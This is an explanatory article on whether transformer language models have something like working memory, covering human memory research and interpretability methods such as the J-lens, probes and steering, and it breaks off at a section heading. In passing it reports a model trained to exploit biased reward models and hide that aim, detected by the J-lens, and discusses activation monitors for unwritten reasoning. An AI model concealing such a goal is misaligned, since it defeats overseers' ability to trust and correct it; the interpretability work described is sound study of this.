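# Working memory in transformer language models: the analogy and the evidence for concepts held in mind

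## What is working memory, and what in a transformer might resemble it?

Working memory is the ability to keep a small amount of information available and use it during a task. A person adding 47 and 38 without paper uses it to remember the carried ten while adding the tens. Psychologists developed the concept to describe people and other animals, but it now also comes up in research on large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one small piece at a time. Researchers can read part of what goes on inside these programs, and they have found models that represent one subject internally while writing about another. For example, a model can represent oranges while copying a sentence about a painting, without writing anything about oranges. A held concept is a concept that a model represents internally while the text it is reading or writing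 is about something else. Whether held concepts amount to working memory depends on what working memory is and which part of a model could provide it.

### Working memory in people

The psychologist Nelson Cowan counted nine definitions of working memory in the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* discussion. One comes from computing and sets no strict limit on capacity, and a language model meets it almost trivially. The interesting question is whether a model has working memory in the narrower psychological sense, where the ability is limited and serves a task.

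Working memory includes short-term storage. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* describes working memory as a mental workspace whose contents a person can manipulate and update, whereas a short-term store may be passive. For example, repeating a phone number only requires storing it, but reciting it backwards also requires manipulating the digits. Unrehearsed material lasts about 15 to 20 seconds in short-term memory, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

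Long-term memory holds what a person has learned, for hours or for life. Some theorists think short-term storage is just long-term memory in a temporarily active state. However, people can repeat a nonsense word such as "blontestaping" the first time they hear it, when their long-term memory contains its sounds but not the word. As further evidence against this view, *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes a patient with a brain injury who had a severely reduced span for spoken items but no obvious general cognitive deficit.

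In psychology, attention is the selection of some information over the rest. It affects what enters working memory and what stays there. But the two are distinct, since people can keep one item in working memory for later while they attend to another.

The best-known theory is the multicomponent model, which Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. They had volunteers reason, understand prose or learn words while keeping irrelevant material in short-term memory. Filling short-term memory impaired performance moderately, while a small load impaired it little or not at all. This suggested that short-term storage was one part of a larger system. In the current version, a phonological loop holds speech sounds and refreshes them by silent rehearsal, a visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations, and an episodic buffer holds a few integrated items in the focus of attention. A central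 executive directs the other parts. Hitch and colleagues think the most important open question in the field is how the executive works.

In Cowan's embedded-processes model, short-term memory is the currently active part of long-term memory, not a separate store, and it contains a smaller focus of attention. Cowan put the capacity at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of elements that a person handles as one unit, such as the letters "FBI" for an English speaker. George Miller's older estimate was seven, give or take two. In Randall Engle's executive attention account, working memory is mainly the ability to control attention, and storage matters less.

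Interference accounts attribute forgetting to confusion among similar items, whereas older accounts attributed it to the passage of time. Early work on the phonological loop suggested that memory traces decay in about two seconds unless rehearsed, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Confusion is easy to demonstrate. When people saw an irrelevant coloured shape after a display of coloured shapes, they sometimes recalled one of its features as part of the display.

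Rival theorists have tried to settle their differences by predicting the results of joint experiments, but the outcome was somewhat inconclusive. Hitch and colleagues cite an analysis that finds five features in all the main accounts: limited capacity, a combination of processing and storage, a central role for attention, rapid forgetting of unattended information, and both help and interference from long-term memory. A comparison with language models is better supported if it starts from these shared features than if it adopts a single theory.

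### Persistent activity or silent storage?

A second dispute is about how the brain holds items in working memory. Since the 1970s neuroscientists have recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that keep firing after a stimulus has gone. This persistent activity seemed to be the memory itself. The rival idea is activity-silent memory, in which an item temporarily changes the connections between neurons and can be reactivated from them without continuous firing. The dispute matters for language models because a transformer could also make a concept available in two ways, by carrying it along or by fetching it from storage when needed.

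*Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Rose, LaRocque and colleagues, 2016) reports a central experiment on silent storage. On each trial, volunteers saw two items, drawn from words, faces and directions of motion. A cue told them which item the first test would concern. A second cue then named either item for a second test, so they had to remember the uncued item during the first test. A classifier trained on brain scans found signs of both items until the first cue. Evidence for the uncued item then fell to the level of a category that had not appeared. When the second cue called for that item, the evidence returned and volunteers answered accurately.

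Rose and colleagues then applied a single magnetic pulse to the cortex two to three seconds after the first cue. The uncued item became readable for a moment in the electrical signal from the scalp. After the second cue, when volunteers no longer needed the item, the team detected no such revival. In a further experiment, the pulse made people more likely to mistake the uncued item for the cued one, which suggests that the pulse had briefly brought back the item itself.

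This is good evidence that an item can remain in working memory while its measurable activity disappears, though scans and scalp recordings measure neural firing only indirectly. The claim that the pulse revives only items still needed is now less certain. In a related experiment with twelve people, Fulvio and Postle (2026), in *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority*, found that the pulse immediately revived the item still held in reserve, and somewhat later also revived an item that was no longer needed.

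On the other side, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, recorded many neurons at once in two macaques. Each monkey saw a spot, waited, and then moved its eyes to where the spot had been. Single neurons fired irregularly, and critics had argued that persistence was an artefact of averaging over many trials, so the team pooled the neurons within individual trials. In one example, when the spot appeared at the location the recorded patch of cortex responded to most strongly, 253 units together fired above their resting rate in 57 of 60 consecutive 50-millisecond slices. When the spot appeared at another location, they did so in only one slice. The team also looked for moments when the whole group fell silent, and found no more than expected by chance.

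Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, had used a similar task with three monkeys and reached a different conclusion. Information about the remembered location switched on and off during the wait, staying on for an average of 192 milliseconds and off for 146. During the off stretches, firing fell to its spontaneous level, but the pattern of connections among neurons, inferred from pairs that fired in quick succession, still varied with the location. Mozumder and colleagues also saw the information weaken at times, but the two teams disagree over whether the raised firing across the group of neurons lapses during the wait.

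An item may still be in working memory even when researchers cannot decode it from brain activity. In *Neural Mechanisms of Linguistic Working Memory* (Desbordes, Piron and colleagues, 2025), volunteers read short phrases such as "green circle right of red triangle" and remembered them until a picture appeared. During the wait, researchers could no longer decode the individual words from the brain's magnetic signals, but they could still decode the complexity of the whole phrase. The memory may have changed to a format that a classifier trained to find words would miss. Likewise, failing to decode a concept from a language model's internal activity does not show that the concept is absent.

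### How a transformer writes a sentence

Large language models are built on a type of neural network called the transformer. A preliminary step splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one token position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in the model's stack reads the residual stream in turn and adds to it. At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, it encodes a prediction of the next token, which a fixed matrix converts into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

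Information moves between positions by attention. The word has a narrower meaning here than in psychology: it names the operation by which one token position takes in information computed at earlier positions. Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, the head compares the query at *t* with the key at each position *s* up to and including *t*, and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

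output(*t*) = Σ a(*t*, *s*) · value(*s*), where a(*t*, *s*) is proportional to exp(query(*t*) · key(*s*) / √*d*)

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors, and the weights a(*t*, *s*) sum to one. The result goes through a further fixed transformation and then into the residual stream at *t*. Other components in the layer then process each position separately.

The keys and values of earlier positions do not change when new text arrives, so most systems store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache saves computation but does not give the model any new ability, because recomputing the keys and values would produce the same results.

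An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates how these parts work. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model processes the prompt before it starts copying. At the position of "citrus", successive layers add information about the word and its context to the residual stream, and each layer stores its keys and values in the cache.

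Suppose the model has just written "ook", a piece of "crookedly". The residual stream at this position starts with little more than the identity of that piece. To continue the copy, attention must find the corresponding place in the original sentence, where "edly" comes next. Attention can also read from the instruction about fruit. The researchers examined the position with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. "Orange" topped the list over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. Some layers instead gave words for the act of thinking, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, "edly" topped the list, and the model wrote it.

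At the next position, the residual stream starts again from the token "edly" and contains nothing about fruit until the layers add it. The vector that represented oranges at the previous position does not carry over. Later positions can access what the model computed there only through attention, and only in layers above the one that produced it, so a result that first appears halfway up the stack is available only in the upper half. Only the token the model has written passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. A brain does not have this restriction, because its circuits feed back into themselves and can sustain a thought without putting it into words.

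### Four candidates for the memory role

Four things in this process could count as the model's working memory. They differ in what they store, how long they keep it and what limits them.

| Candidate | What it stores | For how long | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | The words of the prompt and of the reply so far | While the text fits in the model's context window | The length of the window, and only what is in writing |
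| Key-value cache | Keys and values from every layer at every earlier position | As long as the positions stay in the window | Grows with the text; each layer reads only its own entries |
| Residual stream at one position | Everything computed so far at that position | One pass through the layers | The fixed length of the vector |
| A privileged subset (the J-space) | Concepts the model is disposed to put into words | One position, mainly in the middle layers | About 25 word-related directions at a typical position |

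The visible text works like notes on paper. A model that writes out intermediate steps can read them back later, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that this loop may reasonably count as one of the ways a model computes with its workspace. The channel is narrow because each round reduces all the activity at one position to a single token. It also cannot explain how a model holds a concept that appears nowhere in the text. When the prompt names the concept, as it does with citrus fruit, the model can look back at it throughout.

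The argument for comparing the cache to working memory is that it does a similar job. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, describe human working memory as the mechanism that maintains intermediate results for later use, and they extend the idea to transformers. They point out that matching queries with keys closely resembles theories of human sentence processing in which a cue retrieves an earlier word. The cache also resembles activity-silent memory in that its contents have no effect until attention retrieves them. But nothing in the cache fades while the text stays in the context window, and it stores grammatical information along with whatever matters to the task. In these respects it looks more like a transcript that the model can search than like the few items a person can keep in mind.

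By contrast, the contents of the residual stream at one position are in immediate use, much like the carried ten during a sum, because every later layer at that position reads them. But the stream lasts for only one forward pass, so a concept would have to reappear at position after position to be held over a sentence. Most of what the stream encodes, such as the part of speech of the current word and the length of the current line, is also unlike the contents of working memory, which makes the vector closer to the whole state of a brain at one instant.

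The last candidate is a selected part of the residual stream called the J-space. It consists of the activations that can be written as a sparse, nonnegative sum of J-lens vectors, each of which corresponds to one token in the model's vocabulary. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in activity, and it carried meaningful content only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers. Of the candidates, it has the limit that looks most like a human one, although 25 active directions may represent fewer than 25 concepts, since several can stand for the same one. Its weakness, shared with the rest of the residual stream, is that by itself it lasts for only one position. However, the same words ranked highest at nearby positions more often than chance would predict. Something therefore renews or re-creates the contents, but the analysis does not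 establish what.

These candidates overlap, since the model computes its keys and values from the residual stream, and the J-space lies within that stream. The most plausible counterpart to human working memory may therefore be a combination, in which attention repeatedly fills a small active set from a large passive record. Cowan's model of human memory also places a narrow focus of attention inside a larger store, but that store is the active part of long-term memory, and its contents fade.

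### Working memory and the global workspace

Global workspace theory is a theory of conscious access, meaning the availability of information for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. It describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so contents compete to enter it. In the neural version of the theory, the winning content enters abruptly, in a burst of amplification called ignition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the J-space plays much of this role in a language model, but does not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture or has subjective experience.

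A workspace and working memory are both small and both feed into reasoning, but a workspace makes information widely available at a given moment, while working memory keeps it available for as long as a task needs it. A sudden noise can enter the workspace and be gone a second later, without anyone keeping it for a purpose. Conversely, volunteers in the experiment by Rose and colleagues kept the uncued item for later while it was outside the focus of attention. Evidence that a model broadcasts a concept to many of its components therefore supports the workspace claim directly, but the working-memory claim only in part.

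### Six tests

A concept that can be read from a model's activations at one moment satisfies very little of the definition of working memory. Six tests cover the rest. They draw on three of the five features that the main human theories share: limited capacity, the combination of processing and storage, and the central role of attention. The tests leave out help and interference from long-term memory because these concern how working memory interacts with another system. They also leave out rapid forgetting, which is typical of people but may describe how their working memory fails more than what working memory is, and a system that forgot less could still have working memory.

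- Availability without external prompting: the concept is present when the current input does not supply it. A person still has the phone number after the screen goes blank. A language model's screen seldom goes blank, because attention can return to the word "citrus" in the prompt at every token. A concept that the model picked for itself and never wrote down makes a cleaner case.

- Persistence: the concept remains available over many token positions, including those where it has no bearing on the next word. In people, some cells in the medial temporal lobe that respond to particular concepts stay active for several seconds while a person remembers an item, as *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* reports. For a model, the harder matter is whether a concept found at two positions was kept between them or retrieved twice.

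- Control: instructions or goals can bring the concept in, give it priority or remove it. People manage this at a price. When experimenters offered a larger reward for remembering the first item in a series, Hitch and colleagues found that memory for that item improved and memory for the others got worse, with the total unchanged.

- Use: the concept affects what the model goes on to conclude or do. Detection cannot establish this, since a classifier may recover information that the model encodes and never uses. The researcher has to remove the concept or exchange it for another, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

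- Limited capacity: holding more concepts, or doing more with them, has a cost. Hu and Lewis warn against assuming that the human limit exists in language models or that human tests can measure it there. A model may also score badly because it has misunderstood the task, so a low score needs further evidence before it counts as a sign of limited memory.

- Resistance to distraction: the concept survives other material and other work. It need not stay visible the whole time. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* describes an experiment by Watanabe and Funahashi in which prefrontal activity for a remembered location disappeared during an intervening attention task and came back once the task was over. A model would pass in the same way if the concept dropped out of its activations during unrelated text and returned in time to be used, provided that the later text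 had not named it again.

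## How do researchers detect a concept that a model is not writing about?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence about the painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, it wrote nothing about fruit. The evidence that it was representing oranges came from the thousands of unlabelled numbers in its residual stream. Researchers have several ways to turn such numbers into words, and they can also alter the numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes.

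Most of these methods treat a concept as a direction. Three numbers define an arrow in ordinary space, and an activation's thousands of numbers define an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a direction stands for oranges, researchers can measure how far the arrow reaches along it by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The methods differ mainly in how they find the direction.

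### Looking for a concept chosen in advance

Researchers usually compute a concept vector by averaging a model's activations on text that involves the concept and subtracting the average on comparable text that does not. The subtraction cancels out whatever the two sets of text share. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This gives one vector per concept, and its dot product with any new activation is a score for that concept.

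This method's weakness is that the vector captures every difference between the two sets of texts. If the texts about oranges are mostly recipes and the other texts are not, the vector will partly represent cooking, and a high score may only mean that the model is processing a soup recipe.

A linear probe starts from activations that the researcher has labelled, for instance as "oranges" or "no oranges". Training finds a weight for each number in the activation, so that

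p = logistic(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out close to 1 for the first label and close to 0 for the second. Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Because training searches for whatever separates the examples best, a probe can pick up signals that a difference of averages would miss, but it can also pick up shortcuts. A probe trained on texts that mention oranges may respond to the word "orange" a few positions back. Anyone who wants to use it on held concepts has to test it where the text is about something else.

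Both methods find only what the researcher thought to look for, and both need suitable examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead tried individual neurons inside a model's layers, which can be used without further training or labels. In open-weight models, the neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

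### Reading an activation as a list of words

Lens methods do not require researchers to choose a concept in advance, because they compare an activation with every token in the vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the fixed matrix W_U, which normally converts the last layer's residual stream into token scores, and applies it to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It then lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works fairly well in late layers, since each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it in place. It works poorly in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept along a different direction, so an early layer can represent a concept even when the logit lens produces nonsense.

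The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is the wrong target for detecting silent concepts. Suppose a model has to work out "spider" before answering "8". If activations that represent spiders usually precede the answer "8", the correction can learn to list "8" and leave out "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens did tend to skip to the output in this way, and considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

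The J-lens also corrects each layer, but it derives the correction from cause and effect inside the model. Take one prompt, and imagine nudging one of the numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer residual stream at position *t*. Through attention, it can also shift the final layer at every later position *t′*. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a table of all these sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector, for very small changes. The J-lens averages these tables:

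J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average E runs over source positions *t*, over the positions *t′* from *t* onwards, and over a thousand prompts similar to the text the model learned from. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation *h* from layer ℓ, the researcher computes

lens(*h*) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ *h* ) )

J_ℓ maps the activation into the final layer's representation space, norm rescales it as the model would, W_U scores every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, so a researcher can look for a single concept by taking the dot product of the activation with the row for that concept's token, without scoring the rest of the vocabulary.

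The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to say a word and how the model uses that concept in the current prompt. Suppose a nudge along the spider direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every prompt. In a prompt that asks how many legs the animal has, it also raises the score of "8" by 3. Measured on that prompt alone, the direction seems to mean "8". Over ten prompts, only one of which asks about legs, the average increase is 0.3 for "8" and 1 for "spider".

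Work on single prompts is consistent with this. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes, for one input at a time, a matrix that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, and many of the largest components of that matrix correspond to concepts related to the most likely next token. The J-lens is less exact but uses the same map for every prompt. It is an approximation because it extrapolates from the effects of tiny changes to whole activations, and it could miss a concept whose effects vary so much between contexts that they average out. The main findings held under several changes to the method, such as counting only effects on the present token or averaging over a different number of prompts.

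The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens quite useful too, though it picked up much of the same structure less reliably. One test involved a model that other researchers had trained to please the biased scoring systems used in its training and to conceal this aim. At the start of the model's replies, the J-lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even when the prompt was an unrelated question such as a multiplication problem. The logit lens ranked neither word in its top 25.

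*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the J-lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens and notes that it takes little compute to use after the initial computation. That computation is specific to one model, so each new model needs its own lens, as Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* explains. The review also distinguishes finding the variables in a model from finding the algorithm that computes them. The J-lens does the first, so it can show that "spider" is present at some layer but gives little information about which components put it there.

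### What the J-space is

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. These vectors may span the whole residual stream, in which case some weighted sum of them can reproduce any activation. If the J-space were defined as their span, it might therefore include every activation.

However, only a small number of J-lens vectors are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that have the form

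c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

where the v's are J-lens vectors and *k* is small. They usually choose a *k* of no more than 25 and acknowledge that the number is somewhat arbitrary. The coefficients cannot be negative, so a point in the J-space can include some amount of "orange" or none. For any one choice of *k* tokens, the permitted sums form a cone, and the J-space is the union of all such cones. It is a set of permitted combinations, and no particular neurons make it up.

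Researchers split an activation using an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which searches for the *k* J-lens vectors and coefficients that together reconstruct the activation best. The weighted sum of these vectors is the J-space component, and the remainder is the non-J-space component. The selected vectors are less repetitive than the ranked list. "Orange", "oranges" and "citrus" may all rank high in the list because their vectors point in similar directions, but the decomposition may use one of them to cover most of what they share, which leaves room for something else.

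### Why layers 38 to 92?

The J-space is mathematically defined at every layer, so the case for a workspace in the middle layers depends on measurements. Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers, which they numbered by percentage of the model's depth.

Several statistics change at about the same depths. In the first third of the model, the J-lens scores for different tokens look much like random noise. From around layer 38, a few tokens stand out, and the top token starts to persist across neighbouring positions. The J-lens vectors also spread out at this point, after being bunched in a small part of the space in earlier layers. In the last few layers, the persistence across positions disappears, and the top tokens suddenly become much better at predicting the model's next word. This suggests that the middle layers represent what the model is working on and the last layers prepare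 what it will write.

These statistics all depend on the J-lens, so the early layers may only look empty because the lens cannot read them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names, made by mixing the numbers that represent each name at the model's input. They varied the blend from all of one country to all of the other, for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, and measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unblended names. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly along the line as the blend changed. From around layer 38, it stayed near one end and then switched sharply to the other.

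This is fairly good evidence that something changes in the model at about layer 38, and the abrupt choice between two interpretations resembles the ignition described in global workspace theory. The earlier layers may still hold concepts that a better lens could read. The upper boundary is less certain, because the team placed it after looking at the statistics, without a principled definition of where intermediate work ends and preparation for output begins. Predictions of the next word also sometimes appear inside the band. In some models the transitions are more gradual.

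### Learned features and written descriptions

A lens can only answer in vocabulary tokens. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of directions, called features, from a large collection of unlabelled activations. In a common version, it computes

*f* = ReLU(W_enc *h* + b_enc) and *ĥ* = W_dec *f* + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to the activation *h* while keeping most of the entries in *f* at zero. For a new activation, the output is a short list of active features and their strengths.

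The features come without names, so a person or another model has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. The guess may be too broad or wrong. The concept of interest may also have no feature of its own. Bushnaq (2024), in a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstructions of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Those autoencoders are now old, but a feature list can still look complete while leaving out information the model relies on.

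Researchers can also check the J-lens against sparse autoencoders. Only a small fraction of the autoencoder features align with the J-space, and the rest mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping. In the early workspace layers, the features that aligned best had a stronger effect on the next layer than the J-lens vectors did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses.

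The most expressive methods describe an activation in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and produces a reconstruction of the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original.

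That goal doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the team first trained both copies on summaries of the passages the activations came from, then penalised large departures from that starting point. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, up from 30 to 40 percent after the summary stage. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than in a private code.

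The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were right more often than statements about details, and that statements which recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. But they could only check statements about the input text, and there is no comparable way to check a statement that the model suspects a test or has a rhyme in mind. Statements about held concepts also need care because the verbalizer first learned to summarise text, so it may fill gaps with what the text would lead anyone to expect.

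Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other methods. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that inspect activations directly are increasingly needed, because people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that raises false alarms can still be useful, because people can check them. But a claim that a model held a particular concept at a particular position needs stronger evidence than a written description alone.

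### Changing a concept to see what happens

Researchers can also write to an activation. Suppose, for simplicity, that the residual stream has only three numbers. The direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), so the two are perpendicular and have length one. The third number stands for everything else. If the activation *h* at some position is (3, 0.5, 2), it represents spiders strongly and ants weakly.

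| Intervention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards "ant" with strength 2 | *h* + 2 · v_ant | (3, 2.5, 2) |
| Ablation of "spider" | *h* − (v_spider · *h*) v_spider | (0, 0.5, 2) |
| Swap of "spider" and "ant" | *h* + V(c′ − c) | (0.5, 3, 2) |

Researchers can add a concept by steering, remove one by ablation, or swap one for another. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each concept's vector the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts. For example, if the activation (3, 0.5, 2) contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", subtracting 2.5 units of "spider" and adding 2.5 units of "ant" gives (0.5, 3, 2), with the third number unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude as it completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, its answer changed from "8" to "6".

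Real concept directions are seldom perpendicular. If the ant vector were (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation of (3, 0, 2) would contain three units of "spider" and no "ant", but its dot product with the ant vector would be 1.8 because the spider and ant vectors overlap. The general formula therefore computes the amounts as c = V†*h*, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, a matrix that corrects for the overlap. Here c = (3, 0), and the swap changes the activation to (1.8, 2.4, 2), which contains three units of "ant" and no "spider".

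The team usually swapped concepts at every token position and across a band of layers, because a single edit might have little effect if later layers recomputed the original concept or attention copied it from an earlier position. In some experiments, the team also doubled the strength of the swap. In the first example, that would give (−2, 5.5, 2), with a negative amount of "spider" and more "ant" than there was "spider" originally. A model might never produce such an activation by itself, so a result that appears only at double strength is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

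To suppress the J-space as a whole, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except any that corresponded to the model's ten most likely next words. Removing those might just have stopped the model from outputting an answer it had already computed.

### Information that is present but not used

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Suppose the third number in the activation rises whenever the text is about fruit, but every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe could detect the topic perfectly, yet deleting the number would not change what the model writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

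The J-lens is less exposed to this problem because it is built from effects on the output. But those effects are averaged over many contexts, and a concept that usually matters may have no effect in a particular one. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. After researchers swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French", Claude named French as the language of the passage but still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Its general use of Spanish evidently did not depend on the concept the lens had found.

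An intervention is therefore the stronger test, but interventions and probes both need controls. A common control for a probe is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same examples with randomly assigned labels. If the new probe learns the random labels almost as well as the original learned the real ones, the original's accuracy is better evidence of the probe's flexibility than of what the model represents.

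The main worry with interventions is that any large enough disturbance will change a model's behaviour, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number when the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then took a written description of the model's activation at the end of that code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation at that one token increased the share of odd answers more effectively than adding a random vector did. Every answer was still a number, so the edit had not just confused the model. The edit also did not mention odd answers, so it is unlikely to have worked by promoting particular words.

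Researchers use clamping, which holds part of a model's activity at its original value, to test how an intervention takes effect. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-lens vectors of two items put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. The team then split ordinary concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, though it held only about 6 to 7 percent of the variation in those vectors. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5 percent. Later layers could have produced even that 5 percent by using the remainder to write the new item into the J-space. To test this, the team clamped the relevant J-lens amounts at every position and layer, and the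 effect of the remainder fell to zero.

Swap interventions tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens, as it often was for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that do not match the J-lens vectors for "three" or "four". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

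### What the J-lens cannot read

Each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, and many concepts have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to recognise that the two belong together. A more abstract concept might be spread over so many tokens that nobody would notice it. Gurnee and colleagues have developed methods for deriving similar vectors for words and phrases of several tokens, but they expect that these methods can be improved.

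Longer names would still leave the problem of binding, which is how to represent which concepts go together and how they are related. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" does not show who bit whom. If the model's workspace represents these roles, the J-lens misses them. This matters for the comparison with human working memory, because people have to remember that the circle was green and the triangle red, not just that they saw two shapes and two colours. Written descriptions can express these relations, but they may include invented details.

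At some positions and layers, the top tokens make no sense to the researchers. The concept may lack a one-token name, the researchers may be failing to recognise something real, or the averaging may have introduced noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found evidence for noise in at least some cases, because some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the bad clusters. The J++ lens also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out spurious tokens. In preliminary tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original J-lens, so a concept that the original lens fails to list may still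 be there.

Researchers can also detect a concept that isn't there, because a search of enough places will eventually turn up almost any word. In the experiments on held concepts, a trial counted as a success if the target word ranked first at any layer and any position in the copied text. With 25 layers and a sentence of twelve tokens, the target could have 300 chances per trial. The result is convincing only because the target almost never appeared when the team ran the same test without an instruction to think of the concept.

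## Can a model hold a concept in mind, or put it out of mind, while writing something else?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented oranges while it copied a sentence about a painting, but its prompt had just mentioned citrus fruits. The model may have represented the concept because it was instructed to, or merely because the prompt mentioned it. Only the first would count as control, one of the six tests of working memory. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the instruction while keeping the copied sentence the same.

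The results so far suggest that models have modest control over which concepts they represent while writing something else. Models of very different sizes represent a concept more strongly when the prompt asks them to think about it than when it asks them not to. In Claude models, however, naming the concept in the prompt accounts for much of its representation, and telling the model not to think about the concept does little to remove it.

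### The aquarium experiment

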